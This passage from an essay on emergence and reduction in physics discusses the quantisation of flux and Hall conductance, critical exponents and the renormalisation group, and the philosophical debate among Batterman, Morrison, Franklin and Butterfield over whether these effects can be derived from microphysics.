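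This derivation does not specify what binds the pairs. Weinberg thought that infinite conductivity would presumably survive even if the paired particles were bosons, which, unlike electrons, can share a quantum state. Broken symmetry guarantees that flux comes in units, but the 2 in h/2e comes from the microphysics, which determines which part of the symmetry survives. If electrons condensed in fours, four values of Λ would survive and the flux quantum would be h/4e. Similarly, the circulation of a rotating superfluid comes in units of h/M, where M is the mass of one atom, so the unit changes with the kind of atom.

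### Why the Hall conductance is a whole number

In a magnetic field, electrons confined to a plane can have only certain energies, called Landau levels. Each level can hold eB/h electrons per unit area, where B is the field. Classically, the Hall resistance is B/(ne) for n electrons per unit area. If exactly i levels are full, n is ieB/h, and the Hall resistance is h/(ie²).

This calculation gives the right value, but only at isolated strengths of the field. A perfectly clean sheet would have no plateaus. Impurities create them by spreading each level into a band of energies. Near the middle of the band, the electrons' states extend across the sample. The other states are localised, meaning that their electrons stay trapped in small regions. When the field or the number of electrons changes a little, only localised states fill or empty. These carry no current across the sample, so the Hall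 resistance stays constant until the energy of the last filled states reaches the middle of a band.

One might expect the trapped electrons to reduce the current by their share. Robert Laughlin explained in 1981 why they do not. Bend the strip into a closed ribbon, so that the current flows round it and the Hall voltage V lies between its two edges. Then slowly increase a magnetic flux through the opening from zero to h/e. At h/e the equations for the electrons are the same as at the start, apart from a relabelling of phases. A trapped state does not reach round the opening, so the flux leaves it unchanged. The extended states may move into one another's places, but the same set of states must be full at the end as at the beginning. The only possible net change is that a whole number i of electrons has crossed from one edge to the other, at a cost in energy of ieV. The current is the change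 in energy divided by the change in flux:

I = ieV ÷ (h/e) = i(e²/h)V

The Hall conductance, I/V, is then a whole number of units e²/h.

David Thouless and colleagues soon connected this whole number with topology, the study of properties that survive smooth deformation. Suppose the sheet is closed into a torus, the surface of a ring, with an adjustable flux through each of the two openings. Varying the first flux drives a current, and the second is used to measure it. If the two fluxes are varied around a small loop that starts and ends at zero, the lowest-energy state of the electrons returns with a slightly different phase. This phase divided by the area of the loop is a kind of curvature, and at zero flux it is proportional to the Hall conductance. The total curvature over all values of the two fluxes is 2π times a whole number, the Chern number. Similarly, the total curvature of a sphere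 stays at 4π even if the sphere is dented.

For electrons that repel one another, this argument had a gap. In 1985 Joseph Avron and Ruedi Seiler proved only that the average of the conductance over all values of the two fluxes is a whole number, whereas experiments measure the conductance at a single value of each flux. In *A Personal History of the Hastings-Michalakis Proof of Hall Conductance Quantization*, Hastings (2020) describes how he and Spyridon Michalakis removed the need to average.

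### Theorems about lattices of electrons

Hastings and Michalakis (2013), in *Quantization of Hall Conductance For Interacting Electrons on a Torus*, consider charges on an L × L lattice of sites closed into a torus. They assume that

- the forces have a limited strength and range
- the total charge is conserved, and the charge at each site is a whole number of units
- there is a single lowest-energy state, with an energy gap between it and the next state that does not shrink as the lattice grows.

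From this they prove that the Hall conductance differs from an integer multiple of e²/h by an amount that shrinks almost exponentially as L grows. For every exponent c below 1, the difference is smaller than a constant times exp(−L^c) once L is large enough.

The proof replaces the true response of the electrons to the fluxes with a simulated one, which matches the true response wherever the gap is open and remains well behaved even where it closes. Any influence takes time to spread across a lattice, so changing a flux disturbs the electrons only near the line where the flux acts. Hastings and Michalakis first show that a small loop near zero flux gives the lowest-energy state a phase α proportional to the Hall conductance. They then take both fluxes around one large loop that covers all their values, and show that the phases from opposite sides cancel, so the total phase factor is almost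 exactly 1. The large loop can be broken up into N small ones, a step that *Gapped Quantum Systems* (2021) describes as essentially a form of Stokes' theorem. The hardest step shows that every small loop gives almost the same phase α as the one at zero flux. Hence

(e^{iα})^N ≈ 1

and Nα is very nearly 2π times a whole number. But Nα is also 2π times the Hall conductance in units of e²/h, so the conductance is very nearly a whole number too. Nobody has to work out the wavefunction at any point.

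The theorem assumes the gap. Marcelli, Miyao and colleagues (2026), in *The Colored Hofstadter Butterfly as a Many-Body Quantum Hall Phase Diagram*, prove that the gap exists for a large class of lattice electrons whose mutual forces are weak enough, at any magnetic field strength. They start from non-interacting electrons with a gap and show that it survives when weak forces are added. Precise measurements use large currents, whereas earlier proofs mostly concerned the limit of vanishing current. Marcelli and colleagues also prove that the Hall current is proportional to the electric field, with an error smaller than any power of the field. Anthony Leggett's doubts about deriving Ohm's law therefore do not extend to this version of it, in which the current flows at right angles to the field, although ordinary resistance, which turns energy into heat, is a different problem.

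Laughlin's own argument has also become a theorem. Bachmann, Shapiro and Tauber (2025), in *The index of a pair of pure states*, compare the state of the electrons before and after one quantum of flux is inserted, and prove that the difference in charge is a whole number. Their proof assumes that the original state is *invertible*, which roughly means that one can add a second system to it and then smoothly disentangle the combined system.

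These theorems leave out localisation, which Laughlin and Pines consider essential. A real sample on a plateau usually has trapped states at the energy of the highest filled states, so it lacks the gap the theorems require and has only a *mobility gap*, a range of energies in which every state is localised. *Covariant Wigner–Weyl calculus, non-dissipative transport and the chiral anomaly in inhomogeneous systems* (2026) explains that a mobility gap is enough for exact quantisation if the electrons do not interact, but lists the interacting case as an open problem. *Universality of the topological phase transition in the interacting Haldane model* (2025) adds that mathematicians can typically prove the ordinary gap only for weak interactions. Existing theorems cover interacting electrons with a gap and localised electrons without interactions, but the electrons in a Hall sample are both localised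 and interacting.

### Exact results from approximate calculations

The theorems are enough to undermine the argument from precision. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the conductance of a sample, in units of e²/h, is within a billionth of a whole number. A rough calculation gives 1.9, with an error of at most 0.3. The only whole number in that range is 2, so by the theorem the conductance is 2 to within a billionth.

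The standard microscopic theory of superconductors, called BCS after John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, greatly simplifies the forces between electrons and predicts only approximately the temperature at which a metal becomes superconducting. But it gives exactly h/2e for the quantum of magnetic flux, because the simplified model breaks gauge symmetry in the same way as the real metal.

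Laughlin and Pines could reply that in their Theory of Everything, electrons move through continuous space and repel one another at long range, whereas the proof assumes a lattice with short-range forces. Hastings and Michalakis accept both points. They suggest that other charges screen the long-range repulsion, and say that continuous space is currently beyond their methods. This limits what they have proved. But the proof is still a deduction for a system too large to solve, and the argument from precision was supposed to rule out a deduction for *any* such system.

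The theorem came three decades after the experiment, and nobody would have looked for it without von Klitzing's plateaus. This supports what Laughlin and Pines say about people locked in a room with a Hamiltonian, but not their claim that there is no link to find.

The theorem does support their idea of an organising principle. It covers every Hamiltonian that meets its conditions, whatever the other details of the forces. It also shows that if one changes the Hamiltonian gradually while keeping the gap open, the whole number stays the same for any large enough lattice. This proves counterfactual autonomy for this class of Hamiltonians. But the proof derives the result from the microscopic Hamiltonians, so there is no deductive autonomy within the class. No one has yet derived that a particular piece of gallium arsenide, described by electrons and nuclei, meets the conditions.

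### Changes that would destroy the effects

Laughlin and Pines call both effects "transcendent" because they would stay exact even if the Theory of Everything changed. Crowther suggests they presumably mean changes that preserve the relevant symmetries and whatever else the organising principles require. The theorems can be used to state these requirements more specifically.

A different electron mass, moderately different forces or another arrangement of atoms would leave the quantisation intact, provided that the gap stayed open. Different values of h and e would change the resistance in ohms but not the formula h/ie². Losing charge conservation would matter much more, because if electrons could appear and vanish, the number that crossed from edge to edge in Laughlin's argument would no longer determine the current. The charges must also be whole multiples of one unit. If some particles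 had charge e and others √2 times e, no single amount of flux would return all the equations to their starting form.

The gap closes in ordinary experiments. Between two plateaus, the energy of the last filled states passes through the extended states in the middle of a band, and the Hall resistance takes values that are not of the form h/ie². Heat can have a similar effect. The graphene sample of Ribeiro-Palau and colleagues was accurate to one part in a billion at temperatures up to 10 kelvin, but only to a few parts in a thousand at 100 kelvin. Gallium arsenide standards typically have to be cooled to about 1.3 kelvin. This difference comes from the microphysics of the two materials. In a field of 5 tesla, the lowest Landau levels are about 80 thousandths of an electronvolt apart in graphene and under 9 thousandths apart in gallium arsenide. The material also affects which plateaus appear,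 and graphene has a characteristic one at h/6e². The details of a material therefore don't affect the height of a plateau once i is given and the gap is open, but they help to determine which values of i occur and whether the gap stays open.

Even the exact formula may depend on the laws one starts from. Ribeiro-Palau and colleagues mention theoretical work that questions the formula because of corrections from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. Laughlin and Pines's equation leaves out light. Any such corrections are too small for current comparisons to detect, but if they exist, the formula for the Hall resistance would not stay exact under every change to the microphysics.

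Flux quantisation is fragile in the same few ways. It disappears when heat breaks up the superconducting state, and its unit would change if electrons grouped differently. "Transcendent" is too strong a word for either effect because, although both are independent of nearly every microscopic detail, they depend completely on a few general facts about charge and energy.

### Morrison's defence of principles

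The philosopher Margaret Morrison defends a position close to that of Laughlin and Pines. *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles* (Morrison 2006) argues that symmetry breaking and localisation are fundamental because they predict and explain the behaviour of many systems, in ordinary matter and in particle physics. She prefers to call them *theoretical* principles because she thinks "organising" makes them sound like tools for classification, whereas they come with a dynamical process that produces the behaviour.

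Morrison's main evidence is the success of rough models. The BCS theory explains how electrons pair and at about what temperature, but physicists do not need it to derive infinite conductivity. That follows from the broken symmetry alone, so a different account of the pairing would leave the prediction unchanged. She infers that fundamental physics should include principles like symmetry breaking as well as the laws of the smallest things. She accepts that superconductors consist of electrons and nuclei, but she thinks the higher level depends on the lower for its existence and not for its explanation.

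The case for treating the principles as explanatory is good. Someone who wants to know why lead and tin give the same flux quantum learns more from Weinberg's few lines than from two separate calculations. But Morrison also says that reduction would require deriving the principles from the microscopic equations, "which is not really possible". She supports this only with the same argument from approximate calculation. For the Hall effect, at least, Hastings and Michalakis have derived the exactness from a microscopic Hamiltonian without losing its generality.

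In later work, which Crowther discusses, Morrison adds the objection about common behaviour that also arose for crystals. She concludes that a truly emergent property is one that we *cannot* explain by microscopic details. Crowther agrees that the common behaviour is what matters, but her account of emergence does not require a derivation to fail. Crowther's account fits the evidence better, because the theorem covers all gapped Hamiltonians at once, much as one formula covered all the short-range springs.

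Robert Batterman objects that symmetry breaking alone is an unsatisfying explanation when physicists also have an account of why the microscopic details are irrelevant. Crowther replies that symmetry breaking already explains why the details are irrelevant, since systems with the same pattern of broken symmetry behave alike at low energies. She seems right about the flux quantum in superconductors, though microphysics is still needed to explain why electrons form pairs in so many metals.

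Morrison takes from Laughlin a criterion for when two pieces of matter are in the same phase, and it also fits the theorem closely. Two states count as the same phase if one can be slowly transformed into the other without a quantum phase transition, an abrupt rearrangement of the lowest-energy state. The whole number in the Hall effect is constant along such a path as long as the gap stays open. Morrison presents the criterion as a departure from classifying matter by its microscopic structure. But the path runs through possible microscopic Hamiltonians, and those Hamiltonians determine whether the gap closes.

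### A third of an electron's charge

In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard found a plateau in a cleaner and colder sample of gallium arsenide at a conductance of e²/3h. At that plateau the electrons fill only a third of the lowest Landau level, so the gap cannot come from the spacing between levels. It must come from the electrons' repulsion. In 1983 Laughlin proposed a wave function for N such electrons:

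Ψ ∝ ∏ (z_j − z_k)³ × exp(−Σ|z_j|²/4ℓ²)

Each z gives an electron's position in the plane as a complex number, and ℓ is a length set by the magnetic field. The product runs over all pairs of electrons. It makes the wave function fall steeply to zero as any two electrons approach each other, which keeps their repulsion low.

Inserting one quantum of flux, h/e, into this state moves a charge of (e²/3h) × (h/e) = e/3. Disturbances in the electron liquid should therefore carry a third of an electron's charge. This is consistent with the theorems about whole numbers, because on a torus the liquid has three lowest-energy states instead of one, and it takes three quanta of flux to return it to its initial state. In the view of Bachmann and colleagues, their assumption of invertibility separates the integer effect from the fractional one. Hastings and Michalakis discuss an extension to fractions that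 needs a further assumption about the set of lowest-energy states.

Broken symmetry does not explain this liquid either. In *Making the world from topological order*, an interview by Ball (2018), the physicist Xiao-Gang Wen explains that different quantum Hall liquids have exactly the same symmetry. He distinguishes them by *topological order*, a pattern of quantum entanglement. One sign of this order is the number of lowest-energy states on surfaces of different shapes. Wen calls topological order a new organisational principle, which adds to Laughlin and Pines's list.

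Morrison considers the fractional charge especially damaging to the usual picture of parts and wholes. Many electrons together produce particles with less charge than a single electron, though no electron has split. She concludes that quantities physicists had thought fundamental, such as the charges of particles, can be emergent. But each fractional particle is a local excess or shortage of charge in a liquid of whole electrons, not a piece from which the liquid could be built. The total charge of an isolated sample is still a whole multiple of e. If a third of a charge gathers in one place, charge elsewhere, for example at the edge, makes up the difference. The fractional charge is new in McKenzie's sense, since no single electron has it, but this is compatible with weak emergence.

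Mikhailov denies that the fractional particles exist. He calculated the states of up to seven electrons in a strong magnetic field, and compared them with Laughlin's wave function for up to eight. In his results, the electrons resemble a sliding crystal more than a uniform liquid. This is a minority view, and calculations on so few electrons are weak evidence for it, because most of the electrons in a disc of seven are at its edge, whereas real samples contain about 10¹¹. Several groups have also reported observing fractional charges. Jacak (2022), in *Formal derivation of the Laughlin function and its generalization*, interprets the small calculations differently. He puts the agreement with Laughlin's wave function at about 99 per cent for three electrons, and cites further support from calculations on up to about 20.

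Mikhailov also argues that there can be no precise evidence for Laughlin's function in large samples, because that would require solving the Schrödinger equation for a very large number of electrons. This argument makes the same mistake as the argument from precision. For one simplified short-range repulsion, Laughlin's function is the exact lowest-energy state.

Laughlin guessed the function, however, and nobody has an accepted derivation of it for the real repulsion between electrons. Jacak offers one based on the ways electrons can exchange places on a plane in a magnetic field. He argues that "local quantum mechanics" is not enough without global topological constraints. Even if he is right, this does not make the state independent of microphysics, because the rules for exchanging identical particles are part of quantum mechanics. The fractional effect gives Laughlin and Pines a better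 example of a missing derivation than the integer effect does, but fractions are no better than whole numbers as evidence that a derivation is impossible.

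## Critical points and the renormalisation group

The Hall conductance is the same in silicon and graphene because it is set by a whole number, which cannot change slightly. Near a *critical point*, very different materials also share certain numbers, including one that is about 0.326 in water, carbon dioxide and some magnets. These are not whole numbers or simple fractions, and counting turns or electrons does not give 0.326, so the agreement needs another explanation.

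### Fluids and magnets with the same exponents

Water in a closed vessel can separate into liquid and vapour. As the temperature rises, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until they become identical at the critical point. This happens at 647 kelvin for water and 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide. Similarly, the magnetisation of a piece of iron shrinks to zero as the iron warms to a critical temperature. The density difference and the magnetisation are *order parameters*, quantities that are zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other.

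Let t be the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. Close to the critical point, the order parameter is proportional to t^β. If β is 0.326, reducing t tenfold roughly halves the density difference. Two more exponents, ν and η, describe the fluctuations. A nearly critical fluid contains bubbles of vapour, which contain droplets of liquid, which contain smaller bubbles. The *correlation length* ξ is roughly the size of the largest such region and grows as t^−ν. At the critical point itself, the correlation between two places a distance r apart falls off as 1/r^(1+η).

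In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the liquid and vapour densities of eight fluids against temperature, dividing each density and temperature by the fluid's value at its critical point. The data for all eight fell on one curve, as Batterman recounts in *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017). Leo Kadanoff later proposed that all phase transitions of this kind fall into a few *universality classes*, which depend only on the dimension of space and the symmetry of the order parameter.

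A fluid's density can be above or below the critical density, and some magnets can point only up or down along one axis. Three-dimensional systems like these form the *Ising class*. Iron belongs to a different class because its magnetisation can point in any direction. Superfluid helium has different exponents from ordinary fluids because its order parameter is a wave function, which has two components, a size and a phase. Batterman puts helium in the same class as ordinary fluids, but the 1971 data he uses were too rough to show the difference.

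*Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) gives the best values for the Ising class, ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612, with uncertainty only in the last two digits. Together these give β = 0.3264. Measurements are much rougher. One on a mixture of two organic liquids gave ν of about 0.62, and the 1971 data gave β = 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon.

Chang and colleagues use the *conformal bootstrap*, which requires no model of atoms. They assume that a critical system looks the same at every scale, and work out which exponents are consistent with that for a given dimension and symmetry. This is strong evidence that the exponents are insensitive to microphysics. But one can also start from the parts. Computer simulations of individual spins on a lattice give ν = 0.62998 ± 0.00005, which agrees with the bootstrap result.

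### Helium in orbit

Gravity makes critical exponents hard to measure in fluids. The bottom of a sample is under more pressure than the top, so the whole sample cannot be critical at once. In xenon only a millimetre deep, this distorts the results when t is below about 10⁻⁴. Farther from the critical point, the simple power law is only approximate, so fitting data to it gives a slightly wrong exponent.

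Gravity affects helium's superfluid transition, at 2.17 kelvin, much less, and a 1992 experiment on the Space Shuttle Columbia nearly eliminated its effect. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues describe the experiment in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point*. They applied small heat pulses to helium in a copper sphere and measured how much the helium warmed, with a resolution finer than a billionth of a kelvin. They came within two billionths of a kelvin of the transition and saw no blurring. The heat capacity varies as t^−α, plus a background, and their best fit was α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003. The exponents satisfy 3ν = 2 − α, so ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001.

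The calculations disagree slightly with the experiment. In *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents*, Chester, Landry and colleagues (2019) applied the bootstrap to a two-component order parameter and obtained ν = 0.6718, to within about 0.0001. Simulations give 0.6717. The difference is only about 0.13 per cent, but that is about eight times the experiment's stated uncertainty.

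*New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) treats the controversy as resolved, since the bootstrap's error bars are rigorous. The error is most likely in the fit to the experimental data, which has to separate α from several correction terms. An earlier analysis of the same flight gave α = −0.0105, so the later analysis shifted α by almost six times the earlier uncertainty. Lipa and colleagues expected the cost to keep anyone from repeating the experiment for a long time. The experiment still supports Kadanoff's classes, because 0.6709 is far closer to the calculated value for two components than to the Ising value of 0.630.

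### Averaging over blocks

The *renormalisation group* explains why these classes exist. Kadanoff had the basic idea in the 1960s, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a general method in the early 1970s. It is easiest to follow in the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a lattice of spins, each either +1 or −1. Two neighbouring spins have energy −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. Only the ratio K = J/(k_B T) matters, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so a small K means a hot magnet and a large K a cold one. The method is an algorithm:

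1. Divide the lattice into blocks, for example of three spins by three.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of its nine spins do.
3. Shrink the picture until the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.
4. Find the couplings between the new spins that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones.
5. Repeat.

The new spins usually have couplings that the old ones lacked, for example between second neighbours. Physicists therefore imagine a space with one axis for every possible coupling. A particular magnet at a particular temperature is a point in this space, and each round of the algorithm moves the point. A *fixed point* is a set of couplings that the algorithm leaves unchanged. Each round divides the correlation length, measured in lattice spacings, by three. At a fixed point the correlation length has to stay the same, so it must be zero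 or infinite. An infinite correlation length means the system is critical.

Some small departures from a critical fixed point grow with every round, and others shrink. Physicists call the first kind *relevant* and the second *irrelevant*. The growth rates of the relevant departures determine ν and η. Two materials whose differences are all irrelevant flow to the same fixed point and therefore have the same exponents.

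An experimenter has to tune one quantity for each relevant direction. An ordinary fluid has two relevant directions, so it becomes critical only at one combination of temperature and pressure. The superfluid transition in helium has only one, because rotating the phase of helium's wave function does not change the microscopic laws, and this symmetry rules out the other. Helium is therefore critical along a line of temperatures and pressures, which is one reason Chester and colleagues consider it ideal for tests.

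Irrelevant details have measurable effects. Lipa and colleagues fitted helium data with a formula that multiplies the main power law by a correction, 1 + a|t|^Δ + …, where a depends on the pressure and Δ is about 0.53. The factor |t|^Δ falls from about 0.09 at t = 0.01 to about 0.00002 at t = 10⁻⁹.

### The two-dimensional Ising model by hand

For a square lattice, step 4 produces more and more couplings, so one has to cut them off somewhere. Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found an approximation simple enough to do by hand.

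It begins with a chain of spins. Remove every second spin by adding up the contributions of its two possible values. If its neighbours agree, the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), or 2 cosh 2K. If they disagree, the total is 2. A direct coupling K′ between the neighbours would make agreement more likely than disagreement by a factor e^(2K′), so e^(2K′) = cosh 2K and

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

*Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) writes the same result as tanh K′ = tanh² K. At any temperature above zero, tanh K is between 0 and 1, so squaring it makes it smaller, and K shrinks at every step. The chain therefore behaves like a hotter one at each larger scale, and it has no critical point above zero temperature.

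On a square lattice, removing a spin would couple four neighbours at once. To avoid this, Migdal and Kadanoff first move every second line of bonds onto the line beside it. This bundling doubles the strength of the remaining bonds, as *Renormalization group flow and fixed-point in tensor network representations* (2024) explains, and the spins to be removed now connect only two neighbours each. Replacing K by 2K in the formula for the chain gives

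K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K

This has fixed points at zero, at infinity and at K* ≈ 0.305. After nine rounds, K falls to about 0.04 if it starts at 0.30 but rises to about 1.14 if it starts at 0.31. The fixed point at 0.305 therefore separates the temperatures at which the magnet looks disordered at large scales from those at which it looks ordered.

The exponent ν follows from the slope of the formula at the fixed point, which is 2 tanh 4K*, or 1.68. Each round multiplies a small departure from K* by 1.68 and halves the correlation length. If ξ is proportional to |K − K*|^−ν, then 1.68^ν = 2, so

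ν = ln 2 / ln 1.68 ≈ 1.34

Lars Onsager's exact solution of this model in 1944 gives a critical coupling of ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.441, and a ν of 1. The approximation makes the critical temperature about 45 per cent too high and ν a third too large. With a different cut-off, *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) finds a critical coupling of 0.507, which makes the critical temperature too low. The Migdal–Kadanoff method is exact in one dimension but poor in higher ones, according to *Critical properties of Ising model on Sierpinski fractals*. In three dimensions, where it bundles four bonds together, it gives a ν of about 1.06 instead of 0.63. Physicists later improved on these simple schemes systematically, as *Continued functions and critical exponents* (2023) notes.

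But the approximation correctly predicts a transition in two dimensions and none in one, and it also shows how microscopic differences disappear. Suppose the bonds along every row and column alternate between a strong coupling K₁ and a weak one K₂. The same steps then give

tanh K′ = tanh 2K₁ × tanh 2K₂

After one round, all the bonds are equal. If the weak bonds are half as strong as the others, the critical value of K₁ is about 0.443, so the critical temperature is 31 per cent lower than in a lattice with only strong bonds. But ν is still 1.34, because the same formula applies to both lattices from the second round on. Other irrelevant differences shrink over many rounds.

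### Batterman's question

The physicist Michael Fisher thought that even if a computer could solve the Schrödinger equation for water, carbon dioxide and a magnet, and gave a β of 0.326 each time, we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. Batterman's *Autonomy of Theories* (2017) centres on this problem of how systems that differ radically at small scales can behave alike at large ones. He compares it to asking why all rainbows have the same pattern when the raindrops differ from shower to shower. The drop sizes in one shower may help explain one rainbow, but a collection of such explanations does not explain why the rainbows match.

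As with sound in crystals, deriving β separately for each system would leave the agreement between them looking like a coincidence. Franklin and Robertson think that reductionists who only list the possible realisations, joined by "or", don't address why the systems agree.

Batterman thinks a good answer must show that the behaviour is stable when the microscopic details change, and explain why it still depends on dimension and symmetry. He takes the first requirement from Kadanoff, who imagined turning one material continuously into another, such as nickel into iron. Within a class, this changes the critical temperature and the scale of each quantity but not the form of the laws. A simple example is strengthening the weak bonds in the alternating lattice until they match the strong ones.

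The philosophers Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger think there is a more ordinary explanation, which is that fluids and magnets behave alike because they have the same dimension and the same order-parameter symmetry. Batterman replies that this does not explain why those features matter and others do not. He seems right, although Lange and Reutlinger could use the renormalisation group to explain that.

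His case is strongest for fluids. Reversing every spin in the Ising model leaves its energy unchanged, but no similar exchange turns liquid water into vapour at the same energy. The symmetry between liquid and vapour is only approximate, and it improves near the critical point because the remaining asymmetry is irrelevant under the renormalisation group. One could not find this symmetry just by inspecting the forces between water molecules.

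Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, see no conflict between this kind of behaviour and reduction. They take emergence to mean behaviour that is novel compared with what one would expect from the parts, and reduction to mean deduction with the help of suitable definitions, so the same behaviour can be both emergent and reducible. Butterfield regards universality as multiple realisation, which Jerry Fodor had used against reduction in psychology. A deduction of β for water still counts as a deduction even though β can also be deduced for a magnet. Butterfield adds that these deductions form a family, since one procedure takes many different Hamiltonians to the same fixed point.

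He also warns philosophers not to give the renormalisation group too much credit. Physicists had long averaged over microscopic detail, and older methods had partly succeeded in predicting exponents. Mean field theory, for example, replaces the neighbours of each spin with their average. It predicts universality, because it gives a β of ½ for all these transitions, but that value is wrong and does not vary with dimension.

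Butterfield's family of deductions is a better answer to Batterman's question than a list of separate deductions, because it shows what the different Hamiltonians have in common as they flow under the renormalisation group. The remaining disagreement is about whether renormalisation-group arguments really derive anything from the microphysics.

### Explaining self-similarity from below

Batterman has written that such methods are "not bottom-up derivational explanations". Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, quotes this but argues that the renormalisation group explanation of universality is reducible. He agrees that it is the best explanation and that nobody should replace it with calculations about molecules. For reducibility, he requires only that lower-level facts explain why the higher-level explanation works and justify what it leaves out.

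The method depends on the assumption that a critical system is *self-similar*, meaning it looks alike at different magnifications. Details tied to one length, such as the size of a molecule, then stop mattering at large scales. Franklin therefore tries to explain self-similarity in terms of molecules. Boiling normally takes energy, the latent heat, to break the bonds between molecules. At the critical point, the molecules' thermal energy matches the energy of those bonds, and the latent heat is zero. The fluid is also extremely compressible, so a tiny change in pressure produces a large change in volume. Nothing stops a bubble from growing, and bubbles of all sizes form. They scatter light, which turns the clear fluid milky.

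In a magnet, patches of reversed spins correspond to bubbles. Well below the critical temperature, large patches require too much energy to last. At the critical temperature, they can grow to any size up to that of the sample.

Franklin admits that this account is qualitative. It is also less microscopic than it looks, because it relies on latent heat and compressibility, which are properties of the bulk fluid. For the two-dimensional Ising model, one can argue from spins and bonds alone. A patch whose boundary crosses L bonds raises the energy by 2JL, which multiplies its probability by e^(−2KL). But the number of possible boundaries grows roughly as 2.64^L. These effects balance when e^(2K) is 2.64, at K ≈ 0.485, and patches of every size should then appear. This is about 10 per cent above the exact critical coupling of 0.441.

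Batterman could answer that this still doesn't explain why fluids and magnets both become self-similar, given that they do so through different mechanisms. Franklin and Robertson reply that self-similarity is too common for this to be much of a coincidence, since every fractal has it. That is a fair answer about self-similarity, but it doesn't explain the exponents. Helium and water are both self-similar at their critical points, yet have different exponents because their order parameters have different symmetries. In *Universality Reduced*, Franklin assumes that symmetry and dimension also have a lower-level explanation.

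A related dispute is about which description the explanation should start from. Franklin argues in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* that the field-theoretic version of the method adequately explains universality, but averaging over blocks of spins does not. The field-theoretic version starts with a smooth order parameter and a standard formula for its energy, adds further terms, and shows that most of them are irrelevant. Batterman objects that the standard formula already has the right symmetry and leaves out most of the atomic detail, so it assumes much of what needs explaining. Fisher said that relating this formula to the atoms might be a matter for separate studies. Those studies are the weakest part of the derivation for real fluids, but that is no reason to think they must fail.

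Morrison makes a stronger claim than Batterman. She holds that the renormalisation group is a source of physical information as well as a tool for calculation, and that it imposes constraints from the top down. Franklin instead compares it to calculus. It gives correct predictions only for systems that are nearly self-similar, and the parts of those systems explain their self-similarity. Morrison could answer that someone with a complete list of the forces in water would still not know that most of them are irrelevant near the critical point. But this shows only that people learn something from the method, as they do from any long proof. Franklin and Robertson find Batterman's position ambiguous. He may share Morrison's view, or he may hold only that the best explanation is at a higher level, which is compatible with reduction.

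Some philosophers also deny that the explanation is causal, because it concerns a flow through a space of possible Hamiltonians rather than a sequence of events. Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, argues that the reasons for calling it noncausal fail. On Woodward's account of causes, at least part of the explanation looks causal. For example, making a magnet into a film thin enough to be two-dimensional changes its critical exponents.

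### Infinite systems and real ones

The critical fixed point has an infinite correlation length, which no finite sample can have. Phase transitions in general pose the same problem. Physicists define a transition as a temperature at which the free energy, or one of its derivatives, has a sudden break. For a finite number N of spins, the free energy comes from the logarithm of a sum of 2^N exponentials. Each exponential is positive and changes smoothly with temperature, so the free energy also changes smoothly. A break can appear only as N goes to infinity, yet real materials undergo phase transitions with a finite number of particles.

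Batterman has used this against reduction. If the explanation needs an infinite correlation length, it seems to need something the molecules in a kettle cannot provide. In *Universality and RG Explanations*, he still says that infinite systems are necessary for finding the fixed points, because only they allow the averaging to go on for ever. But he adds that large finite systems start close to infinite ones, so the flow near the fixed point explains their behaviour too.

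That concession is nearly Butterfield and Bouatta's reply. They agree that one deduces the sharp transition by letting N go to infinity. But a weaker, still striking form of the same behaviour appears at finite N, and only this weaker form is physically real. In a large but finite magnet, for instance, the rise in magnetisation is very steep but not perfectly sharp.

It is harder to say exactly when a finite system has a phase transition. In *Less is Different* (2011), Butterfield discusses the philosopher Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a transition if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a break. This fits how physicists talk about kettles, but it also implies that four Ising spins in a square have a transition. Requiring the system to be large would exclude such cases, although any minimum size would be somewhat arbitrary.

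Franklin borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Norton. An *idealisation* introduces a separate, infinite system, whereas an *approximation* describes the real system inexactly. Franklin counts the infinite correlation length as an approximation, because real systems are self-similar over a wide but limited range of scales. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, reject the argument from infinity for another reason. They hold that an explanation shows how the outcome would differ if other things were different, and they argue that a reductionist can use this account to answer the argument. Franklin thinks they omit an important case, in which the system is not nearly self-similar.

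*Explaining universality* argues that the key to the explanation need not involve infinite systems, based on how the method behaves when one treats small departures as linear. The hand calculation makes this plausible, since the formula for K′ came from removing one spin between two neighbours, and ν came from that formula's slope at 0.305. Neither step required an infinite lattice, although repeating the procedure without end would.

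The helium experiment shows how good the approximation can be. Near the transition, the correlation length ξ is about ξ₀t^(−2/3), where ξ₀ is roughly the size of an atom. If ξ₀ is 0.2 nanometres, ξ was about 0.2 millimetres at the closest measurements, still far smaller than the 3.5-centimetre sample. At t = 10⁻¹² it would be about 2 centimetres, and the sample's finite size would begin to blur the transition. Lipa and colleagues also expect that, in space, the transition will stay sharp only down to about this value of t.

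## Fluids and the equations of flow

The renormalisation group explains why materials behave alike in equilibrium, when there is no large-scale motion. Deriving a law of motion from particles is a different problem. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for the limiting processes "which lead from the atomistic view to laws of motion of continua" (quoted in Kenig 2026, *On particles and waves*). Mathematicians have now found these limiting processes for one kind of gas, and their proof shows which assumptions such a derivation needs.

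### Density and viscosity

For a fluid whose density hardly changes, the law of flow is the Navier–Stokes equation:

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u, with ∇·u = 0

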